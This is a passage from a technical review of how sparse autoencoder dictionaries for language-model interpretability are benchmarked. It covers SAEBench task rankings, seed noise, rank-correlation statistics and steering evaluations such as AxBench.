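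Karvonen and colleagues also found it hard to tell TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU apart on many of the measures. A ranking of all seven architectures may therefore have Matryoshka at the top, ReLU at the bottom and the other five nearly tied in between. Small changes in score can reorder those five, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

ReLU, the oldest design, does worst on reconstruction, and every other architecture beats it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But it does about as well as the others on unlearning, and ReLU dictionaries with 65k latents and an L0 above 200 have the best one-latent probing scores in the comparison.

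The probing win deserves some caution. Karvonen and colleagues say that probing scores fall in a narrow range and do little to separate architectures, widths or sparsities. Gao and colleagues had already called their own probing measure "quite noisy", even with 61 datasets. All the dictionaries clearly beat the baseline of 0.65, which comes from probing a single raw entry of the activation vector. One Gemma Scope dictionary with 16k latents scores 0.76 in the SAEBench results on Neuronpedia (page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). Chanin estimates that two single-run scores on this test must differ by 0.035 to be reliably different. That is about a third of that dictionary's lead over the baseline, so a narrow win could easily reverse if someone repeated the test.

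ReLU's result on unlearning is also weak evidence, since it comes from the only unlearning test set that Gemma-2-2B could handle. The 16k Gemma Scope dictionary scores 0.08 on it, which means almost no forgetting. If most dictionaries remove little knowledge under the strict limit on side effects, their scores will be similar even if some have better latents than others.

### Width

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better and score higher on automated interpretability, whatever their architecture. Absorption gets worse for most architectures as width grows from 4k to 65k, but only slightly worse for Matryoshka. SCR scores with a fixed number of deleted latents also fall with width for most architectures but generally rise for Matryoshka. The Matryoshka advantage therefore grows with width and, according to the March 2025 post, may be smaller or absent in narrower dictionaries.

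In the detailed SCR comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, ReLU improved between 16k and 65k latents, although it started from the lowest scores of any architecture. This is an exception to their description of Matryoshka as the only architecture that improves on disentanglement with width. The improvement doesn't make ReLU a good choice for this task.

Two Gemma Scope dictionaries, one with a width of 16k and the other 65k, show how large the effect of width can be. Both are JumpReLU dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores for the 16k dictionary come from Neuronpedia, and those for the 65k dictionary come from Chanin.

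| Measure | 16k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.76 | 0.722 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.88 | 0.852 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.28 | 0.174 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.34 | 0.351 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.39 | 0.345 |

The narrower dictionary scores about 0.11 higher on SCR when the evaluator deletes 10 latents, but the two score about the same when it deletes 500. The comparison is rough because Chanin averaged five runs, and the software settings and the sparsity of the two dictionaries may have differed. Still, the difference at 10 latents is more than three times Chanin's threshold for seed noise.

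Deleting 10 latents edits a smaller share of a wide dictionary, which could explain the lower scores of wide dictionaries on this test. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with between 5 and 500 deleted latents, and most architectures still scored worse at 65k than at 16k. This suggests that the fixed number of deletions isn't the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the wide dictionaries needed more training, since all of them saw the same 500 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues scored snapshots of their 16k TopK and ReLU dictionaries during training and found that many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, so the 16k dictionaries probably had enough data for these tests. The same may not be true of the 65k dictionaries, and Karvonen and colleagues say more training may be worthwhile for larger dictionaries.

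The trend also appears in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which other researchers trained with widths from 16k to 1 million latents on several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As width increased, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. All of these dictionaries are JumpReLU, so the results confirm the decline for one ordinary architecture but don't show whether Matryoshka dictionaries avoid it at 1 million latents.

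### Language model and layer

Different dictionaries win on Pythia-160M, the pool's other language model. Reconstruction follows the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but the patterns on SCR, TPP, probing and absorption differ substantially. In particular, Matryoshka has no advantage on SCR.

Karvonen and colleagues think the cause is the model rather than the dictionaries. These tests rely on the language model having a strong representation of concepts such as professions, and a model as small as Pythia-160M may not have one. They therefore focus on Gemma-2-2B, which is closer to the models people want to interpret. That's reasonable, but it means the evidence for the Matryoshka lead on SCR comes from one layer of one model.

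Scores also depend on the layer. For Gemma Scope dictionaries, unlearning scores are highest at earlier layers and close to zero at the last layers tested (layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B), regardless of width. Probing scores rise at later layers. In the 2024 beta of SAEBench, wider dictionaries consistently did worse on probing in early layers of Gemma-2-2B, but the results were mixed in later layers.

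The ranking also reverses between tasks when dictionaries from a trained model are compared with dictionaries from an untrained one. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on a copy of the model with random weights. The random copy's dictionaries scored much worse on probing and SCR and slightly worse on automated interpretability, but they scored better on TPP, even though the random copy has learned nothing about language.

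Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that TPP is a bad test. Probes on the random model are less accurate, reaching 84% on its full activations versus 94% for the trained model. Lower starting accuracy leaves less accuracy to lose, which on its own should reduce TPP, but weaker probes may be easier to disrupt. Either way, TPP scores from two different models can't be safely compared.

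### Sparsity

No single sparsity is best for every task. A researcher who wants high TPP or RAVEL scores would choose an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range of 20 to 200. That choice would tend to lower automated interpretability scores, which are better in sparser dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

The most surprising difference is between SCR and TPP, because both tests delete latents and measure what happens to a probe. TPP usually rises strongly with L0. SCR has no such simple relationship, and its best scores usually occur at an L0 between 20 and 200. In the beta release, Karvonen and colleagues described the contrast as confusing.

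Sparsity also affects which architecture is best. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka is often no better than the others. TPP and RAVEL scores peak at sparsities where Matryoshka's advantage is less dependable, so the architecture with the highest score on either metric in the whole pool may not be the best one at the usual sparsities.

### How sparsity can make two tasks appear to agree

If scores on two tasks both rise with L0, the tasks will produce similar rankings of a mixed pool of dictionaries even if a different architecture is better on each. The invented scores below illustrate this for architectures A and B, each trained at three sparsities. Rank 1 is the best.

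| Dictionary | L0 | TPP | TPP rank | RAVEL | RAVEL rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.66 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.68 | 5 |
| A | 160 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.71 | 4 |
| B | 160 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.73 | 3 |
| A | 640 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.76 | 2 |
| B | 640 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 |

At every L0, A is better on TPP and B is better on RAVEL, so the tasks always disagree about the architectures. To see how similar the two rankings look across all six dictionaries, we can use Spearman's rank correlation:

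$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of dictionaries and *d* is the difference between a dictionary's two ranks. The two ranks differ by 1 for each of the six dictionaries, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. But at any one L0, TPP and RAVEL rank A and B in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1. A researcher who saw only the 0.83 might wrongly conclude that TPP and RAVEL measure nearly the same quality.

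Differences in sparsity can also hide agreement between tasks. Suppose that A beats B on both tasks at every L0, but scores on the second task fall as L0 rises, as they tend to for automated interpretability. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the ranks on the first task are still 5, 6, 3, 4, 1 and 2, while those on the second are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The squared rank differences now add up to 64, which gives a correlation of about −0.83, even though both tasks rank A above B at every L0.

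Width can have the same effect. For most architectures, both SCR and absorption get worse as dictionaries get wider, so the two measures will agree more across a pool of mixed widths than at a single width.

The same problem can mislead someone testing a new architecture on a single task. In the table, B at L0 160 has a higher TPP score than A at L0 40, although A is better whenever the two have the same L0. A researcher could easily compare dictionaries with different L0s by accident, since several architectures can miss their target L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to train several dictionaries with L0 between 20 and 200, together with comparable baselines, and check whether the new design improves scores across that range. An improvement at several sparsities is also less likely to be noise.

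Comparing rankings at a fixed L0 removes most of the distortion but leaves few dictionaries to rank. For a given language model, width and target sparsity, the SAEBench pool has only seven, and five of them have architectures that are often hard to tell apart.

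## How strongly the task rankings correlate

Chanin's audit is the most direct measurement of agreement between tasks. It covers two panels of four dictionaries each. Chanin scored every dictionary on six SAEBench measures, most of them at several settings, and correlated the resulting rankings within each panel. We first need to know how much we can learn from a correlation over only four items.

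### What four dictionaries can show

With *n* = 4, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 4 × 15 = 60, and the formula reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

Suppose one task ranks dictionaries A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another ranks them 3, 2, 4 and 1. The ranks differ by 2, 0, 1 and 3. The squares add up to 14, so the correlation is −0.4.

The sum of squares is always an even number between 0 and 20, so only 11 correlations are possible. Four dictionaries have 24 possible orderings, and the table shows how many of these give each correlation with a fixed ranking.

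| Correlation | −1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderings out of 24 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A task that ordered the dictionaries at random would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 in size, positive or negative, a third of the time, and at least 0.4 in size three quarters of the time. A perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 tries.

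Near-ties can also change the correlation substantially. In the example, the second task puts D first and B second. If a little noise swaps those two, the ranks become 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the correlation goes from −0.4 to 0. Swapping any two neighbours in a ranking of four changes the correlation by 0.2 to 0.6.

### Agreement on the two panels

All the dictionaries in both panels have 32,768 latents and come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The cross-architecture panel has two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries, one of each type with *k* = 50 and one with *k* = 100. Chanin trained these four on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as the dictionaries in the SAEBench pool, and meant them to be very different.

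The Matryoshka panel more closely resembles how researchers tune a method. Its four variants all have *k* = 100 and differ only in how many nested widths, from one to four, the training loss uses at each step. The training code picks those widths at random between 64 latents and the full dictionary, and always adds the full dictionary. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds, for 300 million tokens per run.

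Before correlating the rankings, Chanin dropped the measures that barely distinguished the dictionaries. For each measure, the filter divides the spread of the dictionaries' average scores by how much a single dictionary's score fluctuates between training snapshots, after removing any smooth trend. A ratio below 1 means scores vary more between snapshots than between dictionaries.

| | Cross-architecture panel | Matryoshka panel |
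|---|---|---|
| Measures that passed the filter | 30 | 17 |
| Average correlation between two measures | +0.44 | +0.08 |

Chanin concludes that SAEBench ranks dictionaries reliably only when they are obviously different. The +0.08 supports the conclusion that the rankings are unreliable for dictionaries without obvious differences. The +0.44 is weaker evidence that they are reliable for obviously different ones, because all 435 correlations between the 30 measures are based on the same four dictionaries, each trained once.

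Sparsity may also explain part of the +0.44 correlation, since half the dictionaries in that panel have twice the L0 of the others. If two tasks both ranked the *k* = 100 dictionaries higher but ranked the architectures in opposite orders at each *k*, their correlation would still be +0.6.

The averages also mix different kinds of agreement. Chanin lists 34 scores for the Matryoshka panel: ten for probing, seven each for SCR and TPP, three for RAVEL, six for reconstruction or dead latents, and one for automated interpretability. Of the 561 possible pairs, 105 are of scores from the same group, such as SCR with 10 and with 20 deleted latents. Only 261, or 47%, are of scores from two different downstream tasks.

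If the 30 measures behind the +0.44 average have a similar mix, repeated settings can't explain all of that correlation. Even if every same-group pair were perfectly correlated, the remaining pairs would still need to average about +0.3. But many of those pairs compare a task with a reconstruction measure, so the average between two downstream tasks could be higher or lower.

On the Matryoshka panel, some settings of the same task give conflicting rankings. The *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 rankings from SAEBench's original probing test correlate at −0.4. SCR with 100 deleted latents correlates at between −0.2 and −0.4 with SCR at 2, 10 and 500, and with reconstruction error and RAVEL. Chanin calls these contradictions, but two random rankings of four items correlate at −0.4 or lower in 9 cases out of 24, so we should expect several such correlations by chance among 136 pairs.

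Chanin also describes the calculation inconsistently. The appendix text says that the rankings use each measure's average over training, after a warm-up. The chart's caption says they use the final snapshots and, for the Matryoshka panel, only one of the three seeds. If the caption is right, fluctuations between snapshots affected the rankings more, which would tend to lower the correlations.

Neither panel includes unlearning or steering. Chanin excluded steering because the available benchmark, AxBench, covers steering methods in general and isn't specific to dictionaries.

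### How repeatable the scores and rankings are

Two tasks can't agree consistently if the score for either one changes each time someone measures it. The thresholds for seed noise in the previous section come from Chanin's five scoring runs on one dictionary. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable gap between two dictionaries scored once each is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

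Here *t* is the 95% cut-off from Student's *t* distribution. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*. By the same reasoning, averaging five scoring runs for each dictionary would lower the multiplier from 3.93 to about 1.5.

To check whether a result would hold after retraining, which repeated scoring doesn't show, Chanin used the three seeds of the Matryoshka panel and split the variation in each score into three parts: differences between the four variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes between snapshots of one training run. The last column of the table shows how well the variant rankings agree between seeds, averaged over the three pairs of seeds.

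| Score | Smallest reliable gap | Variation from variant | Variation from training seed | Variation from snapshots | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.004 | 27% | 8% | 65% | +0.67 |
| Original probing, *k* = 1 | 0.035 | 5% | 71% | 24% | −0.33 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.004 | 25% | 26% | 49% | +0.20 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 9% | 45% | 46% | −0.20 |
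| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | 10% | 13% | 77% | −0.20 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 5% | 1% | 94% | +0.87 |

The gap for TPP with 10 latents is larger than the score itself, which averaged 0.025 on the dictionary that Chanin rescored, so a single TPP score at that setting gives very little information. RAVEL's disentangle score is much steadier than its two components, cause and isolation, because when one went up, the other went down by nearly the same amount. Over the five runs, cause and isolation had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, while the standard deviation of their average, the disentangle score, was only 0.001.

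A repeatable score doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of training methods. RAVEL's score is one of the most repeatable, yet its rankings of the four variants barely agree between seeds. Scoring the same dictionary again gives a similar result, but random variation in training affects the dictionaries about as much as the choice of variant does.

In a simulation with pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials. It exceeds that level for only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire, and the other three are sae-probes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 and RAVEL's disentangle score. The 20% threshold is somewhat unfair to scores that improve steadily during training, because the improvement counts as variation between snapshots.

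For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each seed produced a different winner. If the winners were random, this would happen for about 13 scores, so Chanin uses the result as an illustration and doesn't count it as separate evidence.

The same caution applies to the negative correlations between seeds. A correlation of −0.20 for SCR is weak evidence that a new seed tends to reverse the ranking, because three unrelated rankings of four variants have a negative average correlation about 55% of the time, and an average of −0.33 or lower about 27% of the time. Chanin therefore takes the negative values to mean that the test found no consistent ranking. The average can't fall below −0.47, because three rankings can't all strongly reverse one another. If the second reverses the first and the third reverses the second, the third matches the first.

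Positive values also need caution. Random rankings would average +0.67 or higher about 5% of the time, which is unusual for one score but not among 34. In the sae-probes results, the correlation between seeds is +0.67 at *k* = 1, −0.07 at *k* = 2 and +0.67 again at *k* = 5. There's no obvious reason why the agreement should disappear with a second latent and return with three more, so these numbers are probably too imprecise to rank the tasks by reliability.

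TPP with 500 latents shows that a consistent ranking may still be misleading. Its rankings agree well between seeds, but the score falls as the dictionaries train. The same variant ranks first in all three seeds because its score falls least.

Differences between training seeds don't by themselves explain why tasks rank the same dictionaries differently. If one seed happens to produce a better dictionary, that dictionary should score higher on any two tasks that measure the same quality. Noise in the scores can hide this agreement, and correcting a correlation for that noise requires a good estimate of each task's reliability.

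### Forty dictionaries and two tasks

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) published a larger set of probing and RAVEL scores in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. They scored 40 Gemma Scope dictionaries, with widths from 16k to 1 million and L0 from 11 to 445, on sae-probes and RAVEL. They used the scores as a reference for their own method and didn't correlate them. The table gives the correlation between one-latent probing accuracy and the RAVEL disentangle score, calculated from their scores. Each L0 band has at most one dictionary of each width.

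| L0 | Number of dictionaries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 445 (all) | 40 | +0.96 |
| 19 to 22 | 7 | +0.75 |
| 36 to 46 | 6 | −0.77 |
| 65 to 82 | 7 | +0.36 |
| 107 to 176 | 7 | +0.57 |
| 207 to 445 | 7 | −0.63 |

Across all 40 dictionaries, the two tasks seem to measure almost the same quality. Within L0 bands, however, the correlation averages only about +0.06 and changes sign three times between adjacent bands. Nearly all the agreement in the full set therefore comes from sparsity, since both scores rise with L0 at every width. At a given L0, the tasks don't consistently rank the same width highest.

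None of the five bands provides strong evidence on its own. With seven dictionaries, a correlation must be at least about 0.79 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The L0 values also aren't perfectly matched, especially in the last band, where the narrowest dictionary has more than twice the L0 of the widest. All 40 dictionaries are JumpReLU, so the scores don't show whether probing and RAVEL agree about architectures.

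For that we can use the dictionaries that Vafaii and colleagues trained themselves. They compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and two methods that find the active latents by repeated refinement instead of a single encoder pass. Those two are BeFOND, their new method, and mean-field inference, an older one. They trained BeFOND from three seeds and the others from five.

At a width of 16k, the four methods rank in the same order on one-latent accuracy and RAVEL. At 65k and 524k, the correlation is +0.8 because BatchTopK and Matryoshka rank in opposite order on the two tasks. BeFOND leads on both tasks at every width, so the agreement on the best method is stronger evidence than a correlation over four methods usually is.

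Even so, the agreement depends on how we score the probe. At 16k, BeFOND ranks first on accuracy but third on AUC, behind BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Using AUC instead of accuracy lowers the probing ranking's correlation with RAVEL from 1.0 to 0.2, with the same dictionaries and 113 probing tasks.

### Changing one part of training

Another way to compare tasks is to change one part of the training and see whether the scores rise together.

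On Chanin's cross-architecture panel, longer training raised some task scores and lowered others. Both versions of probing and RAVEL's disentangle score improved for all four dictionaries, but SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per additional billion tokens. TPP with 10 latents rose for all four dictionaries, while TPP with 50 or more fell for all four. These trends are stronger evidence of disagreement than the correlations on the same panel, because they draw on many training snapshots and don't depend on how four dictionaries rank.

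Changing what the dictionary learns to reproduce has more complicated effects. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) followed ordinary training with a short final stage whose loss also includes the KL divergence, which measures how much the language model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. This stage closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions.

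Karvonen then gave dictionaries from the SAEBench pool 15 million tokens of this fine-tuning and scored them again:

| Architecture | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR |
| TopK | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

The pattern for RAVEL and SCR reverses between the two architectures. Karvonen suggests that ReLU had more to gain because its reconstructions were initially worse, or because shrinkage had led it to learn different latents. Either could explain why ReLU changed more, but neither explains why its SCR scores fell. The TopK changes were small and inconsistent, and Karvonen didn't repeat the training with other seeds, so the ReLU results are the better evidence that scores on different tasks can move in opposite directions.

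Whitening is a counterexample. It transforms the activations before training so that no two directions are correlated and all have the same variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. They averaged the scores over both models and several widths and sparsity settings.

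| Score | ReLU before | ReLU after | TopK before | TopK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

For ReLU, all three task scores rose while reconstruction got worse. For TopK, only probing clearly improved, and the changes in SCR and TPP could be due to chance. The task scores conflict with reconstruction here, but not clearly with each other.

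The ReLU result may partly reflect a difference in sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same penalty strengths with and without whitening, but they applied the penalty to the rescaled data, so L0 may differ. The comparison is cleaner for TopK, where *k* fixes the number of active latents, and whitening doesn't improve every task in that case.

The experiments by Vafaii and colleagues allow a more precise comparison of probing and RAVEL, because most of them include several seeds. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, they selected the better of two target sparsities for each task at each of four widths. The tasks favoured different targets in four of the eight cases, but this count overstates the disagreement, because the choice of target affects RAVEL but barely changes probing accuracy. For Matryoshka at 16k, raising the target L0 from 200 to 400 increased RAVEL from 0.718 to 0.731, well beyond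 the variation between seeds, but changed probing accuracy only from 0.768 to 0.767.

With mean-field inference, one-latent accuracy fell from 0.761 to 0.754 as width grew from 16k to 131k, while RAVEL rose from 0.696 to 0.734. Both changes are more than twice the standard deviation across the five seeds. At 524k, however, RAVEL fell to 0.685 and varied much more between seeds, so the two scores trend in opposite directions over only part of the range of widths.

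Vafaii and colleagues also varied how many steps BeFOND takes to refine its latents for each activation. The trained decoder stayed the same, so any difference came from which latents were active and how strongly. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, but RAVEL scores usually kept improving with more steps. The same learned directions can therefore look better or worse depending on the task and the rule for activating the latents.

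### Which pairs have been compared

Researchers have compared some pairs of tasks much more thoroughly than others. The table covers the studies in this section and combines the two versions of sparse probing into one task.

| Pair | Shared dictionaries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probing and RAVEL | Chanin's panels; Gemma Scope and newly trained dictionaries from Vafaii and colleagues | Correlation of +0.96 over 40 dictionaries, but from −0.77 to +0.75 at similar L0 |
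| Probing and SCR; probing and TPP | Chanin's panels; whitened dictionaries from Sarawatula and Klindt; fine-tuned ones from Karvonen | Whitening raised all three scores for ReLU; fine-tuning raised probing and lowered SCR for ReLU |
| SCR and TPP | Chanin's panels; the same whitened and fine-tuned dictionaries | Whitening raised both for ReLU; fine-tuning raised both for TopK |
| RAVEL and SCR; RAVEL and TPP | Chanin's panels; Karvonen's fine-tuned dictionaries | Fine-tuning moved RAVEL and SCR in opposite directions for both architectures; for TopK, TPP rose as RAVEL fell |
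| Unlearning and any of the other four | Karvonen's fine-tuned dictionaries | Direction of change only, with no rank correlation |
| Steering and any of the other five | None in these studies | None |

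## Steering compared with the other measures

SAEBench has no steering test, so the evidence on steering comes from separate studies. These studies show more about which latents steer well than about which dictionaries do.

### How researchers score steering

To steer with latent *i*, a researcher adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations while the model writes a response:

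$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and $m_i$ is the latent's maximum activation on a reference set of texts. The steering factor α sets the strength. If $d_i$ = (0.6, 0.8), $m_i$ = 10 and α = 0.5, the researcher adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to each activation. The encoder affects steering only through $m_i$, so a latent that fires on the wrong texts can still steer well. Sparse probing uses the latent's values but not the decoder, so it can't detect a poor decoder direction.

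Some researchers instead clamp the latent to a fixed value *c* and keep the dictionary's reconstruction error. The activation then becomes $x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$, so it changes less on tokens where the latent already fires strongly.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scoring procedure that later studies adopted. For each concept, the procedure draws ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of requests for testing chat models. The model answers each instruction at 14 steering factors, in up to 128 tokens. A second language model then gives every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it includes the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent. The procedure uses five of the instructions to pick the best factor and computes the score from the other five.

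The steering factor needs tuning because stronger steering damages the answer. Wu and colleagues found that the instruction score fell steadily as the factor rose. The concept score rose and then fell in earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in later ones.

The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its concept, instruction and fluency ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

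If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The table compares this with an ordinary average.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in every respect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On topic but awkward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Mediocre throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good, but without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| The concept word repeated endlessly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

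A latent with no effect on the model would typically produce the fourth kind of answer. An ordinary average would rate such a latent above one that worked moderately well, while the harmonic mean gives it a score of zero.

An answer scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0. Otherwise it scores between 1 and 2, with three ratings of 1 giving a score of 1. We can therefore use the average score to estimate roughly how many answers succeeded, meaning they had no zero rating. If the average is 0.165, between 8% and 17% of answers succeeded.

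### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

AxBench tests both detection and steering on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept, which gave every supervised method 144 labelled training examples per concept. The detection test used about 72 more per concept, including difficult ones that use a related word in a different sense.

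The table gives scores averaged over the four layers for the eight methods that work on activations and have results on both tests. The detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | How it chooses a direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trained to classify tokens | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
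| SAE-A | Latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trained to make answers with the concept more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | Main direction of the differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | Latent whose Neuronpedia description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | Main direction of variation among activations with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

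The two tests rank the methods quite differently, and the Spearman correlation between the two columns is only about +0.29. The linear probe is second best at detection but second worst at steering. Prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894 on steering, higher than every method in the table.

The two SAE rows are the most relevant here because they use the same dictionaries and differ only in which latent represents each concept. Picking the latent by its detection performance raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157.

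However, AxBench compares methods rather than dictionaries. It uses one ready-made Gemma Scope dictionary for each layer, so it can't show whether the best dictionary for detection is also the best for steering. The low SAE scores may also partly reflect poor feature descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to name individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

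### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores that separate latents that respond to a concept from latents that make the model write about it. Both start with the logit lens, which passes a latent's decoder direction through the model's final output step to find which tokens the direction promotes most. The top 20 form the latent's list ℓ.

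The input score measures whether the latent fires on the same tokens that it promotes. Arad and colleagues collect up to 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly and take the token with the highest activation in each. If *T* is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent actually makes those tokens more likely. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience," with and without a strong push along the latent's direction. From the list, take the token with the best rank *r* among the model's predictions, and let *p* be its probability and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change in

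$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

A token with a probability of at least 0.01 must rank in the top 100 of a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost exactly 1. For any latent with a noticeable effect, the output score is therefore close to the probability that the next token comes from the top of that latent's list.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it does nothing at moderate strength and makes the model repeat "school" at high strength, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of the word "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

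Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total, and most scored near zero on at least one measure. High input scores were common in the first half of the model, and high output scores were common in the last third. In the layers between, both scores tended to be low. The few latents that scored high on both often steered toward associated words instead of the concept itself. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

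The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries in the SAEBench pool all come from layer 12 of 26, where few latents are likely to have high output scores. A steering test there might give all the dictionaries similarly low scores, even if the same architectures would score differently at a later layer.

Arad and colleagues improved steering by removing latents with low output scores. The table shows the average AxBench scores on Gemma-2-9B for various output score thresholds.

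| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their best scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported for the same layers. The improvement over their own unfiltered scores is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts attached to the rejected latents, so the filtered averages cover fewer concepts than the scores of competing methods.

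It isn't safe to rank dictionaries by combining steering scores from different papers. For layer 31, two teams steered with the same latents toward the same concepts, yet one reported an unfiltered score of 0.140 and the other 0.387. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain the difference.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the match between latents and concepts in another way. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. If a latent fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench.

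Some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so latents chosen for detection alone steered fairly well. That seems to conflict with the SAE-A result. The results may differ because AxBench requires a latent for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used only the concepts with the best matches. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour aren't consistently the best for steering.

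### Interpretability and steering in 90 dictionaries

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained and compared 30 dictionaries for each of three language models, using five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six target L0 values from about 50 to 820. Each dictionary had 16k latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens. They did not include Matryoshka, the architecture that leads on most SAEBench measures.

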